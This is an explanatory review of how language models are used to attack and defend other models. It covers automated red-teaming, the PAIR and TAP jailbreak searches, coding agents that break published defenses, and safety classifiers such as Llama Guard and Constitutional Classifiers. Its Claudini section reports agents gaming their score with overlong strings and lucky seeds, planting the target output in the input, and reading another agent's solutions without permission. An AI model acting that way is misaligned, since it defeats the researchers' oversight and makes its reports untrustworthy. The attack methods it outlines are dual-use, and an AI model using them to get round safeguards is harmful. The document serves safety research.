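# Using large multimodal models to strengthen adversarial attacks and defenses

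## Testing one language model with another: the idea and its first large trial

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs built to make a machine-learning model fail, and of ways to make models withstand them. The classic examples involve image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier will label a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the picture is altered in the right way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists this example along with self-driving cars that swerved into oncoming lanes.

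In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the episode on its first page.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is text or an image that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It might be hidden in a web page that the model reads. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. White-box access includes the weights. The judge is the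 model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack works. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know the judge and the number of tries.

By 2024 researchers were treating large models both as targets of adversarial attacks and as tools for improving attacks and defenses. AdvML-Frontiers, a workshop held in Vancouver that December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, focused on large multimodal models (LMMs), which handle images or other media as well as text. Its call for papers, *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), divides the subject into "AdvML for LMMs", which covers attacks on these models and defenses for them, and "LMMs for AdvML", which covers the models as tools. The call says little about the second half. It includes "LMM-aided AdvML (e.g., for attack and defense enhancements)"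 in a list of twenty topics but sets no research questions for it.

Srinivasan, Mahbub and Sadovnik (2024) address the attack side of this research in *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines*, a position paper that the workshop accepted. They argue that language models should write the inputs that fool text classifiers. Older methods swap words or characters, which often produces nonsense that a person can easily spot. A language model could write something fluent, get feedback on whether it fooled the classifier, and try again. The paper has no experiments and covers only text. Most work described as using large multimodal models has also used only text.

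Almost three years before Srinivasan and colleagues sketched their loop in 2024, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University ran a version of it against a chatbot at considerable scale. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, credit them with introducing the practice of training one language model to red-team another.

### Gopher against Gopher

In the 2022 set-up, an attacker model writes a question, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. Later systems, from the search methods PAIR and TAP to OpenAI's GPT-Red, keep these three parts but change how the attacker learns or searches.

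The target was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, which a hand-written preamble turned into a polite, inclusive chatbot. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different preamble. The judge was a classifier that Perez and colleagues made by further training a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier gives a probability that a reply is offensive, and the team counted 0.5 or higher as a failure. The method needs only black-box access because it doesn't use the target's internals.

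They tried four ways of producing questions.

In the zero-shot method, the researchers gave the attacker the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the next item. They repeated this until they had 500,000 distinct questions. Gopher's replies were offensive 3.7% of the time, 18,444 failures in all. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, so the test was closer to ordinary conversation than to an attack, and it gives some idea of how the chatbot would have treated people who meant no harm.

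The stochastic few-shot method reuses those results. Before each new question, the researchers added five old ones to the list as examples, picking them with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the old question drew an offensive reply and $T$ is 0.1. A question with $r$ near 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with $r$ near 0. The method changes the attacker's examples without changing its weights.

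Supervised learning changes the attacker's weights. The team trained the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked, making only one pass through them so that its questions wouldn't lose too much variety.

Reinforcement learning starts from that supervised model and goes on by trial and error. The attacker writes a question, Gopher replies, the classifier scores the reply, and an update makes high-scoring questions more likely. The reward is $-\log(1-r)$, which climbs steeply as the classifier approaches certainty, and an output with no question mark earns a flat −3. The trouble is that an attacker under this kind of training tends to find one question that pays and then write it forever. To hold it back, the researchers added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have drifted from where they started:

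$$L = \alpha \, D_{KL} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{RL}$$

Here $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The team ran it at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

The table gives the results from Perez and colleagues, with the human-written questions from BAD for comparison. Self-BLEU measures how closely a question's wording matches others from the same source, so a higher score means less variety.

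| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions themselves offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
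| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The success rate rises with each machine-written row, and the questions become more alike. Weakening the penalty slightly, from α = 0.4 to 0.35, doubles the success rate and removes most of the variety. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Gopher misbehaves when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the attacker produced few other kinds of question.

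This trade-off between success and diversity is a bigger problem for a tester than for an attacker, who needs only one question that breaks the chatbot. A tester who wants to repair the chatbot needs to know the many different ways it breaks, so forty thousand variations on a question about invisibility count as close to one finding.

A higher success rate didn't always come with less variety, though. The researchers also tried the few-shot method with a smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, and strengthened its preference for examples that had worked. Its success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU barely changed (33.1 to 33.7). Its questions became less subtle instead, with the share that were themselves offensive rising from 7% to 36%.

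### How good the evidence was

Reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human-written questions in BAD, though its questions were slightly less varied. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because people had written the BAD questions to provoke other chatbots, whereas every method after zero-shot could learn from Gopher's own failures. The two approaches also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases in Gopher's replies that most reliably signaled offense, 37 never appear in BAD. People tended to provoke by being rude, which the attacker models did less often.

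The count of 18,444 failures also depends on the classifier that flagged them, which was right 84.5% of the time on BAD. The problem is worse for the reinforcement-learning rows, because the same classifier provided the rewards and then scored the results. The attacker could score by making Gopher offensive or by finding replies that the classifier wrongly labels offensive, and the 42.3% figure doesn't show how much came from each.

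Perez and colleagues caught one such error. Their classifier labeled the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as Gopher's replies. In its training data, BAD, the human provocateur always speaks first, so the classifier had learned to associate the first speaker with offensive language. When the team put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second turn in the conversation, the excess disappeared.

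They presented the method as a complement to manual testing and said it would not find every critical oversight. A language model has biases from its training text, so an attacker model will generate far more questions about some subjects than others, and a failure that its questions rarely trigger may be common among real users. Their main remedy was to generate a very large number of questions. A classifier that raises false alarms can still be useful for picking out candidates for people to check, but if it misses a whole class of harm, people reviewing the flagged outputs will not see it.

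For some harms, the judge can be much simpler and more reliable. The team searched Gopher's replies to the 500,000 questions for runs of 13 consecutive words from its training data and found them in 1,709 replies. They also had the attacker write 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, and a pattern-matching rule found numbers in 3,206 of the replies. Some of these numbers belonged to real people and hospitals. Persuasive wording can't fool a rule of this kind, but the rule only works where somebody can write down exactly what a failure looks like.

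The study automated the writing of test questions and the first pass at marking the answers, but left repairs to people. The researchers traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training data. They recommended deleting such material, blocking certain phrases, or training attacker and target together, but did not build a repaired chatbot.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The trade-off between success and diversity also appears in work after Gopher. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured it at OpenAI with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. An attacker model that only imitated an example succeeded 1% of the time and scored 0.24 on their diversity scale. One trained with reinforcement learning, as in the 2022 study, succeeded 96% of the time but scored 0.02. They attribute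 the low diversity to the attacker overfitting to the reward, which doesn't favor trying a different question once one succeeds.

Beutel and colleagues therefore changed the reward. A language model first wrote a long list of varied goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then trained on those goals over several attempts, with a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts. The success rate fell to 86% and diversity rose to 0.15, but only 3% of the jailbreaks achieved the specific goal the attacker had been given. The attacker had mostly learned to produce any unsafe reply. Measured diversity had improved much more than the attacker's ability to follow the assigned goals.

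The problem remains two years later. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft alternated between training attacker and defender models, much as the 2022 team had proposed. The attackers became strong and worked on models they hadn't been trained against, but their attacks became increasingly similar, and two published remedies for this loss of variety didn't help.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the experiment in three runs with small open models. The first-try success rate rose from between 0 and 4% to between 58 and 85%, while the diversity of attacks on any given request fell by 37 to 39%. Part of that drop occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to score as more similar. With length roughly matched, the drop was nearer 30%. Tava also ended training after looking at interim results and tested on only 26 requests,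 so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks lost variety sooner when the defender was frozen than when it kept learning. After twelve updates, the attacker facing a frozen defender had kept about 50% of its original spread, compared with 89% for the one facing a learning defender. This counts against the idea that attacks narrow because the defender learns to refuse more, leaving fewer attacks that work. With one run per condition the evidence is thin, but it fits the older explanation that successful attacks resemble one another more than attacks in general do, so a reward for success alone pushes the attacker toward them. A defender that keeps learning seems to slow the narrowing because attacks that used to succeed stop working.

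Rewarding variety directly is the obvious fix, and it partly works. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term slightly lowered one attacker's success on the kinds of task it had trained on and raised it somewhat on other kinds. The same term made training collapse when added to the configuration that had performed best without it, and the researchers could not explain why.

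## Models that search for jailbreaks: PAIR, TAP and later coding agents

In the 2022 study and its successors, the attacker improved through training, but training it to succeed also made its attacks less varied. Another line of work leaves the attacker's weights unchanged. An off-the-shelf model takes one forbidden request at a time and keeps rewriting it until the target complies.

### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the best-known early method for using a model to search for jailbreaks. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania, a coauthor, later helped organize the 2024 AdvML-Frontiers workshop.

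When PAIR came out, people wrote persuasive jailbreaks by hand, which was slow. The main automated alternative was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a forbidden request and improves the string one swap at a time. It finds swaps that make a compliant answer more likely by using the target's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. GCG needs white-box access and a huge number of queries, and the strings it finds usually look like gibberish. PAIR automates the writing of persuasive jailbreaks and needs only black-box access.

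Chao and colleagues write the search problem as

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

Here $P$ is a prompt, $R$ is the reply, and $q_T(P)$ is the range of replies the target $T$ might give to that prompt, with their probabilities. JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The search has four steps:

1. The attacker model reads the forbidden request, with some instructions and examples, and writes a prompt.
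2. The target replies to that prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply.
4. If the score is 0, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation history. The attacker writes a short assessment of what went wrong and then a new prompt.

The team ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, for at most three rounds each, so one request could use up to 90 queries. They chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second query, and in conversations beyond 50 rounds the attacker got stuck in a loop. A good deal of PAIR's success therefore comes from making many separate attempts, and less from refining each prompt over several rounds.

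The main test used 100 forbidden requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. Against Vicuna, a small open chat model, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and needed an average of 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% and used about 256,000 queries per request. A successful PAIR search took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG ran for nearly two hours on a data-center GPU.

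PAIR also jailbroke Gemini Pro on 73% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%. It mostly failed against Llama-2 (4%) and Claude 2 (0%), which Chao and colleagues attribute to those models' extensive safety training. All of these models are now several generations old.

PAIR's big advantage over GCG was that it needed far less compute. But on a different set of 50 requests, GCG broke Llama-2 54% of the time and PAIR only 10%, so access to gradients could still matter a great deal against a well-trained open model.

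Readable prompts are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary text. A perplexity filter, a simple defense that rejects inputs to which a language model assigns low probability, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The test reused prompts that PAIR had found against the undefended model, so an attack adapted to the filter might have succeeded more often. PAIR's prompts also transferred better to other models. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

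Larger attacker models didn't always perform better. Against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 69% of requests, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna itself. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training and trouble producing the required output format lowered GPT-3.5's success rate.

### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identifies two inefficiencies in PAIR. Its parallel conversations all start from the same instructions, so many of the opening prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Trained attackers also lose variety, but here it happens without any training. The attacker also drifts off topic, so most of its prompts no longer ask for the forbidden information.

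Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has the attacker write several revisions of each prompt and discards the weak ones at two points. In the main experiments, the attacker wrote four revisions per prompt, and the search kept at most ten prompts after each round and ran for up to ten rounds.

Suppose ten prompts remain from the previous round. The attacker writes four revisions of each, making 40. An evaluator model, GPT-4 in these experiments, deletes those that are off topic. If it deletes 15, the other 25 go to the target. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 ends the search. If no reply gets a 10, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

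The tree starts from a single request, so the first round produces four prompts and the second at most 16. A search can use at most 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 queries, but searches usually ended much sooner. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 39.6.

The table gives success rates from Mehrotra and colleagues, first against the target alone and then against the target with Llama Guard added. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, replaces any reply it labels unsafe with a refusal.

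| Target | PAIR | TAP | PAIR, with Llama Guard | TAP, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 39% | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% | 22% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 48% | 44% |

Llama Guard barely reduced TAP's success on the GPT models, though it lowered PAIR's success on two of them. In the last row, PAIR's success on Claude 3 Opus doubled when the guard was on. This is probably noise, since each cell covers only 50 requests and a filter that can only turn replies into refusals has no obvious way to help an attacker. Small differences elsewhere in the table are also weak evidence.

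Both of TAP's additions helped. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers gave that version 40 separate runs per request to make up for its fewer queries. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Success fell despite the extra queries because only ten prompts survive each round, and off-topic prompts can push out all the useful ones. Leaving off-topic prompts in the conversation history also made the attacker more likely to drift again.

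GPT-4 both guided the search and graded the final results, much as a single classifier had done both jobs in the 2022 study. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also graded the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. In the human grading, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 90% to 74% while PAIR's stayed at 60%, so TAP's lead shrank from 30 points to 14.

A poor evaluator can also make the search fail. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator repeatedly misclassified failed attempts as jailbreaks and ended the search early.

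PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in Chao and colleagues' paper and 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' paper, but the two figures aren't comparable because the test setups differed. Chao and colleagues used 100 JailbreakBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 requests from another collection, with Vicuna as the attacker, GPT-4 as the judge and an older release of GPT-4 as the target. The average query counts aren't comparable either, because Chao and colleagues averaged over successful searches only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures, which use more queries.

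### PAIR and TAP against newer models

Researchers now use PAIR and TAP as standard tests, and results on newer models vary widely. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models for robustness to PAIR on a scale where 100 is safest. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. All four scored about 95 or higher on a separate test of direct jailbreaks, so that test alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

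Whether GCG or TAP does better has also depended on the target. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG did better on the older models Vicuna (100% vs. 75%) and GPT-3.5 (99% vs. 78%). TAP did better on GPT-4o (36% vs. 15%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (17% vs. 2%).

A similar gap appears with prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted both methods to attack AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. TAP succeeded in about 4.5% of attempts on GPT-5, while GCG strings built on open models succeeded in under 1%. TAP's low per-attempt rate somewhat understates the risk. A version that searched for one attack to use across many tasks succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but over repeated tries it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

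*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tests TAP on the most recent target models and counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges call the reply harmful. TAP succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. This panel is probably stricter than the single GPT-4 judge used in the original paper, where TAP had a 90% success rate, so better defenses may not explain the whole drop.

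The same study tested a persuasion attack with one attempt and no feedback. It worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5, where searching clearly helped, but 7.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, within about one percentage point of the full tree search.

Low scores can also reflect a weak attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Running PAIR with its original Mixtral attacker against a 2026 model would therefore be a poor test of how that model holds up against a 2026 attacker.

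### Agents that break published defenses

In PAIR and TAP, a language model writes each attack itself. A coding agent can write a program that produces attacks, which is closer to what researchers in adversarial machine learning do.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break published defenses for image classifiers. They started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 46 whose defenses they could get running, with 51 implementations in total. They added 24 easier cases from a Google self-study course, which re-implements real defenses in simple, readable code.

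The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each pixel. It has to alter the images so that the defended classifier mislabels them, and it succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level. These success rates are more trustworthy than most of the jailbreak figures above because a program can run the classifier and count its errors, without a judge model.

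Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four tasks in order. It gets the defended classifier running on an image, then makes the whole calculation differentiable so that it yields usable gradients. Next, it uses the gradient to attack in a single step, and finally it repeats that step to build an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had usable gradients.

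The gap between the exercises and real research code was large:

| Agent | Exercise defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test made only of exercises would have missed most of that progress and greatly overstated what either model could do in practice.

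Much of the difficulty had little to do with security. In the first version, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but even giving the agent the attack paper didn't help much. These figures only cover models up to 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the 37% is best read as a historical result.

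### Claudini

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked agents to invent better attack algorithms. The agents worked on the family of white-box methods that descends from GCG. Each method looks for a short string $x$ that makes a model produce a chosen sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next chosen token, given the string, its surrounding context and the earlier chosen tokens. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the whole sequence approaches one.

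The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It started with code and results for 33 published methods, plus a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, checked the score and repeated the process. The researchers then tested the algorithms on targets the agent hadn't seen.

One experiment attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best published method got 47.5% of these past the classifier, while the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. Published methods had reached a lower loss on the development query, so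 the agent's algorithms did better because they generalized better. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reports a 40% success rate, against at most 10% for existing methods, so the size of the improvement seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

In the other experiment, agents developed attack algorithms by trying to force small models to output random tokens. The researchers then tested these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest published method after automated tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, where attacks had a tenth of the computing budget, Opus 4.6's algorithm reached 84% and one by Kimi K2.6 reached 92%.

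It is impressive that an algorithm developed on random tokens also worked on a hardened model ten times the size, but the goal was easy because the attack only had to make the model print one fixed word. The safeguard experiment is also incomplete, since a message that gets past the classifier may not get a harmful answer from the model behind it. Both attacks also need the target's gradients, which companies don't release for their closed models.

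The agents mostly recombined known methods. Opus 4.6 built its best algorithm in the random-token experiment by merging two earlier versions, which it had assembled from published techniques, and then changing the settings dozens of times. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers think their set-up may be partly to blame, because the agents could only test complete attacks, while a person would try smaller ideas along the way.

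To see how much the agents depended on earlier work, the team took away the library of published methods and left only GCG. Opus 4.6's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Conventional automated tuning of the published methods had reached 1.41, so without the library, Opus 4.6 did worse than a much simpler program that had it. The agents still had internet access, which Opus 4.6 used to find another published method, so the experiment didn't test whether they could invent a method from scratch. These results suggest that the agents were very good at improving existing human research and much weaker without it.

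Panfilov, Romov and colleagues argue that a new defense should at least have to withstand attacks from agents like these before anyone believes its robustness claims. That seems reasonable for open-weight models, where researchers can run the whole loop automatically. But people still had to watch the agents. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began gaming the score by using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its reported loss fell sharply, but its results on unseen queries didn't improve. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that put the desired output into the starting input, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, it detected that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The team halted the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

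## Models as safety classifiers and judges

A safety classifier, such as the OpenAI safeguard model that the *Claudini* agents attacked, screens inputs or outputs and blocks the forbidden ones. A judge does nearly the same job, but researchers use its verdicts to calculate an attack's success rate rather than to block messages. One model can do both jobs; Llama Guard filtered replies in the TAP tests and judged replies for Chao and colleagues.

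### Llama Guard

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to check conversations against a policy included in its input (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023). Most moderation tools at the time enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's question from a chatbot's answer. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to check either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any categories the text violates.

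The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's red team labeled about 14,000 examples by hand. To teach the model to follow whatever list it was given, the researchers sometimes deleted an example's violated category from the list and relabeled the example "safe". A company can therefore adjust the policy by editing the list, without retraining the model.

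The current version, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. It has 12 billion parameters and 14 categories, which now include privacy, defamation and false information about elections. It classifies text and images together, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* warns that it isn't designed to classify images on their own and doesn't support AI-generated images. These limits are a weakness in a filter that attackers will probe.

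The *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card on Hugging Face reports results from Meta's in-house tests. The classifier caught 69% of unsafe replies in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. When the prompt contained a single image, it caught only 41% of unsafe replies, which was still 10 points better than its predecessor, and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Llama Guard needed people to label its examples. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic had language models write most of the training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

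1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An attacker model also invents new attacks, which puts the 2022 DeepMind idea to work on the defender's side.
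4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, plus a pool of harmless material. One screens what users send and the other screens what the model writes.

When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new training data. The permitted entries matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block chemistry in general.

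The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, since users expect to see text as it appears. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{NTP} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p$ is the classifier's prediction after the first $T'$ of the reply's $T$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{BCE}$ penalizes wrong predictions, more heavily when they are confident. $\mathcal{L}_{NTP}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, which helps keep training stable, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The classifier learns to predict from the start of a reply whether the whole reply will be harmful, so the system can cut it off partway.

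Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reported 3,000 hours of testing is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which averaged 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all of their reports.

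However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a deployable filter. A filter that refuses this often is also much easier to make robust.

The more successful participants also relied mostly on exploiting the grader, a language model that compared each answer with a list of expected technical details. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was weaker than the safeguards. When they gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% of the replies passed the grader.

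Anthropic then built a more practical version with a new constitution, limited to chemical weapons. Its blog post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

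The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems. The scope of the constitution also affects how often a system refuses. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

A public challenge in February 2025 let people attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. In one week, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two people, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

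The challenge made some things easier for attackers than they would be in a real attack. Attackers learned at once from the automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the result shows that the prototype's clean record didn't carry over to a week of public attack. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, apparently because it was a safety-trained model reading harmful text.

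### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first system checked the input and the output separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless alone even when the two together were harmful. In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which made three changes. The second and third were mainly meant to offset the extra computation the first requires.

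The first change was to replace the separate request and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the request. This made disguised answers easier to recognize, but it took 50% more compute than the old system because a larger model had to read everything.

One two-stage system reduces computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computation, since the user never sees it, so the first classifier can be weaker and flag more readily. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Together with more efficient models and software, this design cut computation by a factor of 5.4.

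The last change replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway while producing text. At each token $t$ the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

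Training the probe was tricky because each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. The team therefore averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weighted the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

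with $\tau$ set to 1. Tokens with high scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore pays almost nothing for a low score on the harmless opening. In a harmless one, a single stretch of confident suspicion is expensive, as it should be when one alarm can cut off a reply.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination worked better than pairing two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

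The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with human red-teamers. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added compute, old system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
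| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

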